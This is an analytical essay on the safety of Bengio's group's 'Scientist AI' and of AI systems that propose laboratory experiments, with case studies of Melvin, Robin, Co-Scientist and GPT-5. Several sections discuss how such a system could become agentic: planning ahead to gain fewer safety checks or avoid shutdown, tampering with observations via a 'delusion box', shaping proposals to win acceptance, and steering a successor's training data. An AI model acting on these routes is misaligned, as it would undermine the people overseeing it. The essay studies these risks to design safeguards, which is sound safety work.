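Statisticians have developed ways to choose experiments more cautiously. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, treat the choice as a game against an opponent who may distort the assumed model within a set limit. The solution is to update less on each result and prefer experiments that would stay informative under the worst allowed distortion. In one test, they divided subjects between two options whose results varied more than the model assumed. The typical error in the final estimates fell from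 0.106 with the standard method to 0.071 with a well-chosen level of caution. In a second test, fitting a straight line, the error fell only from 0.257 to 0.247.

*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a different method, which did about as well as the standard one when the model was right and tended to do better when the model was wrong. Somebody still has to decide how far to distrust the model. Too much caution makes every experiment look uninformative, and even the right amount does not add a theory that the model is missing.

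### Unreliable estimates, costs and sequences

Even with the right theories, the system could misjudge an experiment's information gain. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) found no estimator that was best for every kind of data. For one large family of neural estimators, the number of samples required grows exponentially with the true mutual information. This problem is worst for rich measurements, such as microscope images or the activity of thousands of genes, because they can supply more than the 1-bit maximum of a yes-or-no reading. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) reports more encouraging results for data with a simple underlying structure. On artificial data with 500 dimensions, its methods gave reliable estimates from as few as 256 samples.

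The Scientist AI's task would be easier than that of most of these estimators, which must work from samples alone. It could generate as many synthetic examples as its computers allowed, and the Predictor would supply the probabilities directly. But the logarithm magnifies errors in small probabilities. If the Predictor gave a rare result a probability of 1% under some theory when the correct figure was 0.1%, the training target for that result would be wrong by up to 3.3 bits.

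A search for the highest estimated gain tends to find experiments whose gain the system has overestimated. Abdulsamad and colleagues measured this effect on a problem with ten adjustable settings, using noisy estimates of the standard information gain. On average, searches that didn't allow for the noise chose designs about 10% worse than the best available, while a randomised policy that did allow for it lost only 2.5%. The result favours some randomness, though their policy concentrates much more heavily on the best designs than proportional sampling would. As a different precaution, *Improved Off-policy Reinforcement Learning in Biological Sequence Design* (2024) recommends keeping the search close to existing data when the reward model may be inaccurate.

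Information gain also doesn't account for what an experiment costs. Jain and colleagues suggest dividing the gain by the cost and using the result as the reward. In the machine example, the accurate meter provides 7.7 times as much information per reading as the unreliable one. If each accurate reading cost ten times as much, the unreliable meter would provide more information for the same money. When people run the experiments, the cost would have to include their time, which is harder to price than a reagent.

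The reward can also account for feasibility. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the mutual information by several measures of whether a molecule would make a practical drug, including how easily a chemist could synthesise it. They warn that a poor balance between these terms can produce molecules that are uninformative or impossible to make. Huidobro-Meezs and colleagues instead blocked invalid choices while Grinch was building a design. For one target state, this reduced the search from nearly 3,000 samples to fewer than 1,000. Such rules work well when engineers can write them down, but often only the people who work in a laboratory know its practical limits.

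The system also needs a way to identify which uncertainties matter. A generator that seeks information about whole theories may use up experiments on differences between them that would never affect a decision. Jain and colleagues allow a narrower target, such as the set of molecules that are both effective and safe. *Goal-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Causal Learning* (2025) applies the same approach to causal models, with a method that chooses interventions for what they reveal about a particular question, such as how one variable affects another. People would have to supply that question, and their choice would shape everything the generator proposed.

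Choosing one experiment at a time can miss a good sequence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Y's meter was wired backwards. Taking a single reading or checking the wiring would each provide 0 bits of information about whether X causes Y, but doing both would provide 0.147 bits. A generator rewarded only for its next step would propose neither, unless its target also included whether the meter was wired backwards.

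An experienced technician would probably check the wiring anyway. Software can also plan ahead. The goal-oriented method trains a network to choose each intervention as part of a whole sequence. Jain and colleagues note that planning sequences takes considerably more computation. Such planning also makes the generator more like reinforcement learning, because the network learns to take steps now for a later reward.

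## Does choosing experiments turn the predictor into an agent?

A system that proposes experiments because they would be informative, then uses the results to propose more, seems to have an objective, which is to reduce its uncertainty. It also seems to have a way of acting, since people carry out its proposals. Together with its intelligence, these would give it all three components of agency, two of which Bengio's group set out to restrict.

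The Predictor only returns probabilities, so any agency that arises from choosing experiments would belong to the whole loop, including the experiment generator, the people in the laboratory and the retraining after each batch of results. The danger would depend on what determines the proposed experiments and how far ahead the system plans.

### Where is the objective?

Training does not reward the Predictor for making its posterior less uncertain. The generator's reward is expected information gain, but the procedure that Bengio and colleagues outlined in 2025 calculates it entirely from simulated results, assuming that somebody has performed the experiment. If an engineer switches X on in the two-component machine and learns a great deal, the generator receives no reward for having proposed that experiment. The result only changes the posterior, and with it the rewards for the next round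 of training.

If being goal-directed means preferring one outcome to another, the generator is partly goal-directed. It has no preference about whether Y comes on, because swapping Y's "on" and "off" labels would leave the expected gain at 0.147 bits. But it does prefer a world in which somebody switches X on to one in which nobody touches the machine.

The 2025 procedure scores a proposed experiment as if somebody had already performed it, so the reward doesn't depend on whether people accept the proposal. A developer could undo that protection with what looks like a practical improvement, multiplying the reward by the chance of acceptance to avoid wasting proposals. If a laboratory accepts only 20% of proposals like this one, the reward falls from 0.147 to 0.029. If different wording raised the chance of acceptance to 60%, the reward would rise to 0.088 for the same experiment, so training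 would favour persuasive proposals.

One way to tell an agent from a source of information is to ask whether the system's outputs would change if people responded to them differently. An adviser with a hidden goal would reverse its advice if it learned that its client always did the opposite, whereas a rain forecast would stay the same. By this test, the generator is a source of information if it scores one experiment at a time, because it would propose the same experiments whether the laboratory planned to run all of them or none. It would count as an agent if it were rewarded for having its proposals accepted.

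### Planning several experiments ahead

A generator that looks only one step ahead will miss useful combinations, such as checking a meter's wiring before taking a reading. Reinforcement learning can find them. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a way of training language models to choose experiments in sequence. Each proposal earns credit for the information expected from it and from the experiments that the model would go on to propose:

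Score = gain₁ + γ × gain₂ + γ² × gain₃ + …

The sum stops after a fixed number of steps, and the discount factor γ reduces the value of later steps. An earlier approach, attributed to Blau and colleagues (2022), used the gain from one sampled result at each step. This method uses the expected gain instead, which removes much of the randomness from the training signal.

Reinforcement learning can also take place in simulation, so the generator's use of simulated results does not distinguish it. The more important difference is how far ahead each one plans. Suppose every experiment in a laboratory yields 0.1 bits and the gains add up. The system could instead use one turn to request a second instrument, which would yield no information that turn but double the gain from every later experiment. A system that counts only the next step would never make the request. Over two steps, both choices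 yield 0.2 bits. Over three, making the request yields 0.4 bits, compared with 0.3 without it, and over ten it yields 1.8, compared with 1.0. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, the request would never yield more, however many steps the system counted.

A request for an instrument is harmless, but the same calculation applies to anything that would bring more information later, including a larger budget, fewer safety checks or protection from being switched off. Bengio's group avoided agents because of these instrumental goals. The 2025 paper describes the reward only for single experiments, but it does not prohibit planning sequences of them.

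Bengio and colleagues consider whether their system might behave like a reinforcement-learning agent in a simulated world. They answer that it has no explicit reward, considers many theories and responds to questions of every kind without remembering earlier ones. This describes the Predictor better than the generator, which has an explicit reward and produces only experiments. The generator does sample from many good options instead of always choosing the best. However, they also warn that sampling high-probability plans might mimic reward maximisation, and the more strongly developers tilt the sampling towards high rewards, the smaller the difference between sampling and maximising becomes.

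### Agents whose only goal is knowledge

An autonomous agent can have gaining information as its only goal. Orseau proposed such an agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, as a midpoint between Solomonoff induction and AIXI, two mathematical ideals. Solomonoff induction predicts data by averaging over all the programs that could have produced it, giving more weight to shorter ones, much as the Scientist AI's prior does. AIXI uses the same kind of averaging to choose actions that maximise a reward. Orseau's agent also chooses actions, but only to explore its world, so it needs no teacher to supply rewards.

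Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, distinguish two versions of a knowledge-seeking agent. An entropy-seeking agent looks for observations it cannot predict. An information-seeking agent maximises expected information gain over its lifetime, so its goal is a long-term version of the generator's reward. The two are equivalent in a deterministic world, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that chance events distract the entropy-seeking agent. It could watch coin tosses forever, while the information-seeking agent would move on because it would gain no information from them.

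No computer could run either agent exactly. Leike and Hutter prove that, for a finite lifetime, a program could eventually settle on nearly optimal behaviour, but nobody would know when it had done so. In their ideal form, knowledge-seeking agents learn their environment perfectly in the long run, whereas AIXI may stop exploring too early. Orseau and colleagues show in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* that the information-seeking version learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. It also avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps.

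That last property helps an agent explore, but it is worrying in a laboratory system. A shutdown would end the agent's learning, so an information-seeking agent that could foresee one would have a reason to prevent it.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau studied a related danger by giving four ideal agents a "delusion box", which lets them rewrite their own observations. The agent that maximises reward sets its reward to the maximum. If its average reward without the box were 0.5, it would start to cheat once it was more than two-thirds sure that the box existed. The agent that seeks a particular goal fakes the observations that would show success, and the agent that seeks correct predictions feeds itself a predictable sequence. The fourth agent, which seeks knowledge, has no reason to keep using the box, because the box blocks information about the outside world.

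Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agents' code, so the agents can die. The reward-maximising agent now behaves as if its only aim were survival. The knowledge-seeking agent still behaves as intended, although the threat of death makes it "somewhat more timorous". Ring and Orseau argue for these results informally, and most of their arguments are about idealised agents that no computer could run.

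The two-component machine shows why faking evidence does not help an ideal learner. If the learner knows that someone has rigged Y's meter to always read "on", every theory predicts the same reading, so the expected gain is zero. A trained network is less secure because its model may leave out the rigging and so overestimate how much it would learn from a faulty measurement. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose ruling out tampering and also treating the AI's own computations as outside the hypothetical world in which the experiment takes place.

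### Oracles that act through their users

An AI that only answers questions is called an oracle. Researchers were discussing the risks of oracles long before the Scientist AI, and Bengio and colleagues cite work by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) and by Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017). The basic difficulty is that people act on the answers, so an oracle that maximised its accuracy over many years could score well by giving answers that made the world more predictable, much as the prediction-seeking agent used the delusion box.

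Even an oracle without such a goal may have to choose between forecasts when they affect the outcome. Suppose a laboratory assigns its best team to an experiment if the forecast chance of success is above 50%, and a junior team otherwise. The best team succeeds 80% of the time and the junior team 20%. Either 80% or 20% would be a correct forecast, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the oracle gives.

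The 2025 paper suggests asking for the probability given that the AI's answer has no influence, for example because someone deletes it immediately. The forecast would then depend only on which team the laboratory would have chosen anyway. This assumption has to be consistent with the data, because otherwise the conditional probability becomes zero divided by zero and any answer would satisfy the training objective. A second copy of the system could check whether showing people the first copy's answer would cause harm.

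This approach suits questions about experiments fairly well. The result of switching X on does not depend on who suggested it, so the system can estimate the information gain without considering its own influence. But a proposal is useless unless people see it, and seeing it still affects them. In the 2026 safety paper, Bengio and colleagues have the Predictor estimate the consequences of releasing each possible answer. If several answers would prove correct once released, the scaffold, ordinary code around the Predictor, chooses among them by an explicit rule, such as preferring the one with the lowest risk of harm.

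The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, so it cannot carry a plan from one to the next. The system as a whole does have a memory, because the human-run loop feeds results into the next dataset, but this memory contains records of what happened and no intentions. To pursue a plan over several rounds, each new version of the Predictor would have to work out the plan again from those records.

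### Consequence-invariant training

Most earlier work on oracles tried to contain a superintelligence that already existed. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues try instead to prevent the Predictor from developing preferences at all. Their consequence-invariant training works as follows:

1. Developers fix the dataset and the prior, which together determine the posterior.
2. The training loss measures how far the Predictor's answers are from that posterior. It is zero only if they match on every question.
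3. Nothing in the loss, the update rule or the choice between saved versions may depend on what releasing the Predictor's answers would bring about. This covers predicted and desired effects as well as observed ones.
4. The Predictor still learns to forecast the effects of its answers. It treats each released answer as an intervention, and the training code stops any learning signal from passing back through that answer.
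5. If people later observe those effects, they may record them in a larger dataset, but only for a subsequent training run.

The third rule forbids explicit rewards, and a stricter mathematical condition is meant to capture the idea behind it. Swapping possible futures that are equally likely under the prior, while leaving the past unchanged, turns a Predictor into a swapped counterpart. If training does not favor any particular future, it should treat the two the same way.

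Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves one step left or right at a time. The Predictor's forecast sets the chance of each move, between 25% and 75%. To steer the number towards 5, the Predictor would forecast a move right whenever it was below 5 and a move left whenever it was above. But left and right are equivalent in the prior, so a consequence-invariant Predictor's behaviour at −3 must mirror its behaviour at 3. If it pushes right at 3, towards the target, it must push left at −3, away from it. It therefore cannot steer towards 5 from both 3 and −3. It could still steer towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection depends on finding a genuine symmetry in the world, and the paper does not establish how many exist in realistic cases.

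The generator could not satisfy the third rule, because its reward depends on information gain, which is a predicted consequence of performing an experiment. This does not break the rules for the Predictor, provided the two networks are trained separately, but the safety argument for the Predictor cannot simply be extended to the generator.

An appendix to the 2026 paper addresses the closest objection, that a competitive AI would have to run experiments and gather information. Bengio and colleagues reply that human processes or explicit, audited scaffold code can supply the agency, so that the system's goals are not hidden in learned weights. The generator only partly fits this description. Its objective is an explicit formula, but it is a neural network whose weights may approximate that formula badly or in a biased way. It might be safer to let the network suggest candidate experiments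 and have ordinary code use the Predictor's probabilities to calculate each one's gain, so that people could at least check how the system reached a score.

The same appendix allows the system to use tools, such as database searches and simulations, only to reduce the error in its answer to the current question. The Predictor is trained to approach the posterior on its existing data and "not to resolve uncertainty any further than that". If that posterior gives each of two theories a probability of 50%, a Predictor that reports 50% has no error to reduce. A laboratory experiment could still show which theory is true, so the rule for tools does not cover the experiments in the human-run loop.

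### When one system chooses its successor's data

The human-run loop can follow the fifth rule exactly and still create feedback. The current system helps choose the experiments, and their results enter the dataset that the next Predictor learns from. Bengio and colleagues point out that the current training run gives no reward for manipulating future data, because it uses only the data already collected. Their mathematics does not allow a Predictor's answers to cause any record in its own dataset, but it does allow them to cause records in a later one.

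The Predictor also learns from results without being selected for producing them. If Y comes on after the engineer switches X on, the next Predictor will give more weight to the theory that X causes Y, and less if Y stays off. Neither result counts as a success, and developers don't keep a version of the Predictor because it produced one. This remains true even if they retrain every hour, although very frequent retraining would make the loop respond to the world almost as quickly as an agent does.

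The paper's neutrality condition, that nobody has selected the data to steer the Predictor's later effects, is harder to assess. Choosing experiments for their information gain seems to satisfy it. Bayes' rule supports that view, because it does not penalise data for having been chosen cleverly:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × product over experiments of [P(choice | earlier data) × P(result | theory, choice)]

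If each choice of experiment depends only on the recorded data and chance, its probability is the same under every theory and cancels out when the theories are compared. Only the results affect which theory is favoured.

This limits what even a malicious chooser could do. Suppose two theories start out equally probable, one of them is exactly right, and every result enters the data. The chance that the evidence will ever favour the false theory by 99 to 1 is then at most 1 in 99, whatever experiments the chooser picks and whenever it stops. The chooser could more easily keep the next system ignorant, for example by never proposing a test of a drug at 200 milligrams. A well-calibrated Predictor would then stay uncertain about the high dose, and the guardrail would keep blocking it.

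The protection fails if the true theory is missing. In the machine with a hidden cause, switching only X made the system wrongly confident that Y causes X. A chooser could deliberately produce that error by proposing only experiments that switch X, without falsifying any records.

An overconfident system can perpetuate its mistakes without anyone intending it. It rarely proposes the experiment that would expose a mistake, so the next version has the same gap in its data and the same confidence. Neither of the Scientist AI papers discusses this cycle, but it follows from using one system's estimates to choose the next one's evidence. The 2026 safety argument would not cover the resulting harm, because it excludes harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data. Laboratories could weaken the cycle by having people choose some experiments independently, or by choosing some at random. They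 could also record which system proposed each experiment, so that later versions could account for how the data were produced.

A deliberate version would be harder to produce. To steer its successor, a Predictor would have to misjudge many experiments in a coordinated way while remaining accurate elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues argue that such patterns are rare among possible Predictors and that training has no reason to seek them out. Their main theorem puts this as a bound:

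chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, among those with a similar loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They expect both to be small but cannot calculate either for a real system.

The theorem applies to one Predictor, and the paper leaves open whether its guarantees still hold when several interact, as successive Predictors do through their data. Even if the bound held separately in each round, the risks could add up. For example, a one-in-a-million chance per round could reach one in a thousand after 1,000 rounds.

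Bengio and colleagues say that selecting data that steered a Predictor towards a particular effect would be difficult, and very unlikely to happen by accident. Neither their discussion of the theorem nor their conclusion covers a Predictor that helps choose its successor's experiments. The closest passage is in the conclusion, where they argue that attributing each claim to its source gives some protection against poisoned data but does not stop attacks that affect the training data systematically. Attribution would not help much here, since every measurement could be genuine. The human-run loop therefore does not necessarily violate the neutrality condition, but it makes that condition depend on how the generator behaves, and there is no comparable safety argument for the generator.

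The choice of generator could also bring back the kind of selection that the rules exclude. Suppose a company tries several generators and keeps the one whose proposals lead to the most patents. No training run has used a real-world reward, but the company has selected the generator for its effects on the world. The rules forbid choosing between saved versions of the Predictor in this way. For the scaffold, the 2026 paper requires explicit, audited criteria, such as accuracy on fixed data and predicted harm. Developers would need to limit the choice of generator just as strictly.

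### Does the distinction survive greater capability?

A more general objection is that agency depends on how people use a system as well as how developers build it. A program that rates chess moves is only a classifier, but it becomes a chess player if somebody always makes the move it rates highest. Similarly, a laboratory that automatically ran the top-ranked experiment would turn a list of scores into a sequence of actions. It therefore matters whether people would really refuse proposals, but that does not settle what the system itself is optimising.

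The chess example shows that the boundary between predictors and agents is not sharp, but systems whose outputs people use can still differ in how dangerous they are. A powerful agent is dangerous because it chooses outputs to bring about a result, even when people try to prevent it. Training is more likely to produce this behavior if it rewards real outcomes, measures them over long periods, and connects the system closely to the world. A program trained to raise a company's share price over several years, with thousands of actions a day, would be at one extreme, while a network trained to match probabilities on a fixed dataset is near the other.

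The systems that choose experiments fall between these extremes:

| System | What it is scored on | How far ahead | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Match with the posterior on fixed data | No planning | People who use its answers |
| One-step generator | Simulated information from one experiment | One experiment | People in the laboratory |
| Sequence planner | Simulated information from several experiments | Up to a set limit | People or machines |
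| Knowledge-seeking agent | Expected information over its lifetime | To the end of its life | The agent itself |

Developers could move from the second row to the fourth without changing the kind of reward. They would only have to lengthen the horizon and let the system act for itself, and both changes would make it a more efficient experimenter. The case for calling the generator non-agentic therefore depends more on design limits that someone has to maintain than on information gain being a harmless objective.

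Greater capability could also weaken some of the defences. A system that models the world in enough detail will probably include itself in the model, even if no question mentions the system. It might infer from its records which experiments an earlier version proposed, and predict how the laboratory would respond to the next proposal. Such knowledge is not a goal, and the Predictor is supposed to forecast the effects of its own answers. But the knowledge would make any accidental goal easier to pursue and harder to notice.

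If developers have to reach a fixed level of scientific ability, a less agentic system might need a larger network or more computing power, because planning and acting are useful for research. If accidental agency becomes more likely as networks grow, that could offset part of the benefit of the safer training method. Bengio and colleagues expect the opposite for the Predictor, because more computing power should bring it closer to the posterior, which has no preferences about the future. That argument does not extend to the generator, because more computing power would bring it closer to a different target. If developers had set that target to cover many experiments in advance, the generator would become a better planner.

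## Do people still decide when an AI proposes the experiments?

Bengio's group would let people choose which of the generator's proposals to run, but someone also has to choose the question, such as whether a drug is safe at 200 milligrams, and draw up candidate experiments that could answer it. After a candidate is selected, someone has to approve it as safe and ethical, carry it out and interpret the result. A person who can only approve or reject proposals can stop a dangerous trial but can't run a better one that the AI never listed.

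Software has already helped scientists decide which experiments to run. Melvin, a search program that the physicist Mario Krenn wrote at the University of Vienna in 2014, designs experiments in quantum optics. Robin, from the laboratory FutureHouse, and Google's Co-Scientist propose hypotheses and ways to test them, so far mainly in biomedicine. In 2025, OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio used the language model GPT-5 to improve a standard laboratory procedure.

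None of these systems is a Scientist AI. Melvin searches for designs that meet a target, and the other three are agents built on language models, the kind of system Bengio's group wants to avoid. The projects show how people and software can divide the work, but they do not test whether a Scientist AI would be safe.

| Decision | Melvin | Co-Scientist on liver fibrosis | Robin | GPT-5 on cloning |
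|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | People | People | People named the disease; Robin chose the mechanism and the test | People |
| Candidates | Program | Three from the AI, two from a scientist | AI | AI |
| Selection | Program, then people | None; the laboratory tested all five | AI ranked the drugs; people decided how many to test | AI, apart from delays over missing reagents |
| Approval | People | People | People | People, mostly in advance |
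| Execution | People | People | People | People |
| Interpretation | People | People | AI, with a human check | People counted colonies; the AI used the counts |

### Designs that people could check by calculation

Krenn and his fellow doctoral students spent months at a blackboard trying to design an experiment to produce a particular quantum state. According to Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?*, Krenn then ran the program Melvin on the problem overnight and had a design by morning.

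*Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Malik and colleagues, 2015) describes how a program called Melvin searches for experimental designs. People give Melvin a set of optical components, a starting state for the photons and a test for the property they want. Melvin arranges components at random, calculates the quantum state that each arrangement would produce, and applies the test. It simplifies and reports any design that passes. One search had about 10¹⁵ possible arrangements. In roughly 150 hours on a laptop, Melvin found 51 designs, each for a different form of entanglement, a link between particles that classical physics cannot explain.

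Melvin can also keep a successful design as a new component for later searches. On another task, it found all four target transformations with this ability, each in less than four hours on average, but missed two of them in 250 hours without it.

The people who set the problem also limited the answers by choosing what went in the toolbox. It had no filters for dimming light, so Melvin used beam splitters to discard half the light instead. Its designs still included a technique that was new to Krenn and colleagues. In 50 of the 51 designs, one of the four light paths from the photon sources never mixed with the others. The physicists worked out that this excludes cases in which one source emits both pairs of photons.

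Krenn describes another surprise in *AI Finds A Way* (2026). He expected two sources to produce entanglement in at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions, because he assumed each would emit one pair of photons. Melvin found a state Krenn had thought impossible, and working out why it was possible revealed a connection between quantum optics and graph theory.

Anton Zeilinger, Krenn's adviser, liked the overnight design immediately, but the experiment took four more years to succeed. Robert Fickler, who worked on it, told Quanta Magazine that the group could have found the design without Melvin but had not. *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) credits the approach with a dozen new experiments in laboratories around the world.

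Zeilinger did not have to trust Melvin, because established physics predicts what each arrangement should do and anyone can repeat the calculation. A Scientist AI's proposals would be harder to check, because when plausible theories disagree about an experiment's result, no accepted calculation predicts it.

### Choosing from an AI's list

In biomedicine, people usually have to test a suggestion to find out whether it is right. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, scientists give the AI system a research goal, and its agents generate, criticise and rank hypotheses. Scientists reviewed the existing drugs it suggested for acute myeloid leukaemia and chose which ones to test. Some drugs and combinations worked against cancer cells in the laboratory. They would still need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment, according to Nature Asia's press release on the research,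 *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

In a small study of liver fibrosis, a form of scarring, an AI and a person each chose drugs to test. Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) reports that Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford, asked the AI, Co-Scientist, for three drugs and picked two himself. His laboratory tested all five on human liver cells. Two of the AI's three blocked fibrosis, and neither of Peltz's did. The AI's best choice, the cancer drug vorinostat, blocked 91% of a damage response that can lead to scarring.

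Five drugs are too few to show that the AI chooses better. If exactly two of the five worked, a random split would put both among the AI's three 30% of the time. Peltz had chosen his two because they were prominent in the fibrosis literature, which may be a poor way to find a new treatment.

In another test, José Penadés and Tiago Dias da Costa, microbiologists at Imperial College London, gave Co-Scientist a question that they had already answered with unpublished experiments. The team had been thinking about the topic for over ten years, according to Imperial's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. Co-Scientist returned the hypothesis they had confirmed, along with others that were not very good. They could pick out the right one because they knew the answer. Scientists with a new question would have had to test the weaker ideas too, or guess which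 to leave out.

The AI system Robin made more of the decisions. People named the disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is a leading cause of blindness. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system reviewed 151 papers, compared ten possible disease mechanisms and chose to look for drugs that boost phagocytosis, the process by which retinal cells clear away debris. After reviewing about 400 more papers, it proposed 30 existing drugs. A second language model ranked them by comparing two at a time, and people tested the top five on cultured cells.

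One of the five, a research compound called Y-27632, increased phagocytosis. Robin then suggested measuring gene activity in the treated cells. The activity of ABCA1, a gene that helps cells pump out fats, had tripled. Robin also proposed more drugs based on the first results, and people tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. It inhibits the same enzyme as Y-27632.

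People made several decisions that could have affected the results in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), although the paper calls the intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven". Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of photoreceptors, the debris they normally clear, but the laboratory used *E. coli* beads because they were available. People also took the doses from the literature, choosing the highest when they found several, and told Robin what type of analysis to run. They fixed the order of its steps after noticing that it almost always used its tools in the same sequence.

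Somebody also has to judge how new a proposal is. Ghareeb and colleagues wrote that nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration. But Gao, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Ripasudil alleviated the inflammation of RPE cells*, had already tested the drug on the same line of retinal cells and found that it reduced inflammation, which they linked to macular degeneration. Robin's new idea was therefore the narrower one that this class of drug might treat the dry form by increasing phagocytosis.

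FutureHouse's 2026 update reports further validation in primary human retinal cells and describes a second candidate, KL001, an experimental compound that has never been given to people. *RPE With ROCK-Mediated Epithelial-Mesenchymal Transition as a Key Contributor of Subretinal Fibrosis* found that ripasudil suppresses gene activity linked to scarring in retinal cells. This is another reason to study the drug in macular degeneration, but the paper does not test Robin's explanation. Neither of Robin's candidates has yet been shown to help patients.

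### Running almost everything the AI proposes

OpenAI and Red Queen Bio left fewer decisions to people once the work had started. *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an attempt to improve molecular cloning, in which biologists join pieces of DNA and put them into bacteria that copy them. People chose the task, the starting procedure and the measure of success, which was the number of bacterial colonies carrying the new DNA. They also forbade certain methods, such as cell extracts.

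GPT-5 then proposed eight to ten ways of joining the DNA in each round. Scientists tested them, counted the colonies and gave the best results back to the model for the next round. They postponed proposals that needed reagents the laboratory did not have, but otherwise offered no guidance beyond clarifying questions. The prompts stayed the same so that any new idea would clearly be the model's own.

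Over five rounds, the scientists tested 44 reactions. The best one that held up added two proteins, RecA and gp32, which help matching strands of DNA find each other. It was 2.6 times as efficient as the original. The scientists checked the explanation by leaving out each protein in turn and found that either one alone made the reaction worse than the original.

A separate change to the step that puts DNA into bacteria improved efficiency 36-fold. GPT-5 proposed spinning the cells down in a centrifuge and removing half the liquid before adding the DNA. Together, the two changes produced 79 times as many verified clones from the same amount of DNA. Most of the gain therefore came from the second change, which the scientists found by testing 13 proposals in a single round. The model had received no feedback on that step, so the 79-fold improvement is weak evidence that repeating the loop helps.

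The first measurements were also unreliable. The scientists tested each condition only once in the initial screens, and when they retested the eight best reactions, many showed smaller effects. This is likely whenever people pick the highest of many noisy results. If all 44 reactions had been equally good and each measurement had a standard error of 30%, the best would still have looked about two-thirds better than average. In a loop, such a result can also influence the next round of proposals before anyone discovers the mistake. OpenAI's final comparisons are more reliable because they used three independent experiments.

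### Would a reviewer notice a bad proposal?

The number of proposals that people accept does not show how carefully they reviewed each one. People may accept nearly all of an AI's proposals because the proposals are good, or because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough.

Suppose 5 in every 1,000 proposals are hazardous and a reviewer working alone would catch 80% of them, so one would get through. If seeing the AI's recommendation reduced the catch rate to 40%, three would get through, although the reviewer would still appear to approve sensible experiments almost all the time. Researchers could measure this effect by planting hazardous proposals in a list and showing the AI's recommendations to only half the reviewers. The Robin and GPT-5 projects did not include such a test, so their successes don't show how well people would resist bad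 advice.

Robin provides some evidence on how consistent expert judgement is. When Ghareeb and colleagues showed experts the same pair of drug proposals twice, the experts made the same choice 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The language model that ranked the drugs repeated its choice 88% of the time, and on average about seven of its top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten. This consistency doesn't show that the model's rankings were accurate. The researchers had based its instructions on experts' earlier choices, so it could have repeated the experts' mistakes more reliably than they did.

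These experts were judging scientific promise, which is often harder to assess than danger. A biologist could see that GPT-5's cloning reactions used familiar, low-risk materials without knowing which reactions would work best. Reviewers should judge promise and danger separately, because a reviewer who rejects anything unfamiliar will lose good experiments. Biologists generally avoid spinning down the fragile cells used in cloning, yet spinning them down produced the largest improvement in the GPT-5 study. Similarly, a physicist who checked proposals only against his expectations would have thrown out Melvin's impossible state.

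Danger is harder to judge when the experiment is meant to test for it, as in the 200-milligram trial that the guardrail would block. A reviewer can't predict any better than the AI whether that dose damages the liver. Reviewers may also miss a hazard spread over several experiments that each look harmless, and they have little chance of noticing it if they see only one proposal at a time.

The published projects involved few hazards for people to find. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio chose a benign system and limited the task because better biological reasoning can also help people cause harm. Robin's laboratory tested drugs on cultured cells. Both choices reduced the danger before the AI had proposed anything, which may protect people better than relying on someone to spot a problem later. But as a result, neither project tested whether people or the models would recognise a dangerous procedure.

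Eren and Perez (2025), in *Rethinking Science in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, recommend independent oversight bodies for experiments that AI systems plan and carry out, similar to existing ethics and biosafety committees. These bodies would examine possible misuse, the source of the data, the reliability of the AI's reasoning and the arrangements for stopping an experiment. Approval would require that people can override the system and that it is introduced gradually, with records that others can inspect. A committee with no stake in the results may find it easier to refuse an experiment than the scientists who want to run it would. Its members would still have to understand the proposal, and Eren and Perez argue for such committees without giving evidence of how well they work.

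The number of proposals could also overwhelm reviewers. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and funders. If a system proposed 1,000 experiments and a reviewer spent 15 minutes on each, the review would take 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. An AI could shorten the list first, but then the AI would be doing most of the selecting.

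### Knowledge that nobody has written down

People who perform an experiment also use tacit knowledge, meaning skills and judgements they cannot fully put into words. Robin produces only an outline of an experiment, so scientists have to work out the details. For example, they have to know when a dish of cells looks healthy enough to use.

The cloning project gives a rough idea of how much manual skill can matter. Human scientists and a robot each carried out the original procedure and one of GPT-5's modified versions. The modified version was 2.39 times as efficient as the original when humans carried it out and 2.13 times as efficient when the robot did. But the robot produced only about a tenth as many colonies as the humans with either procedure. OpenAI suggests that the robot needs better liquid handling and temperature control, and that it missed some of the nuances of handling cells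 by hand. The robot's results still showed which procedure was better, so a lack of manual skill need not mislead an AI that only compares options. It would matter more in an experiment where a tenth of the normal yield was too little to detect.

Tacit skill also has a drawback, because if a result depends on how somebody handles the cells, another laboratory may fail to reproduce it from the written instructions. OpenAI found that one family of promising reactions seemed particularly sensitive to small differences in the state of the cells or the handling of the DNA. A Scientist AI that received only the colony counts could mistake a scientist's good technique for an effect of the reaction. Repeating experiments and having different people perform them would reduce this risk but take up more laboratory time.

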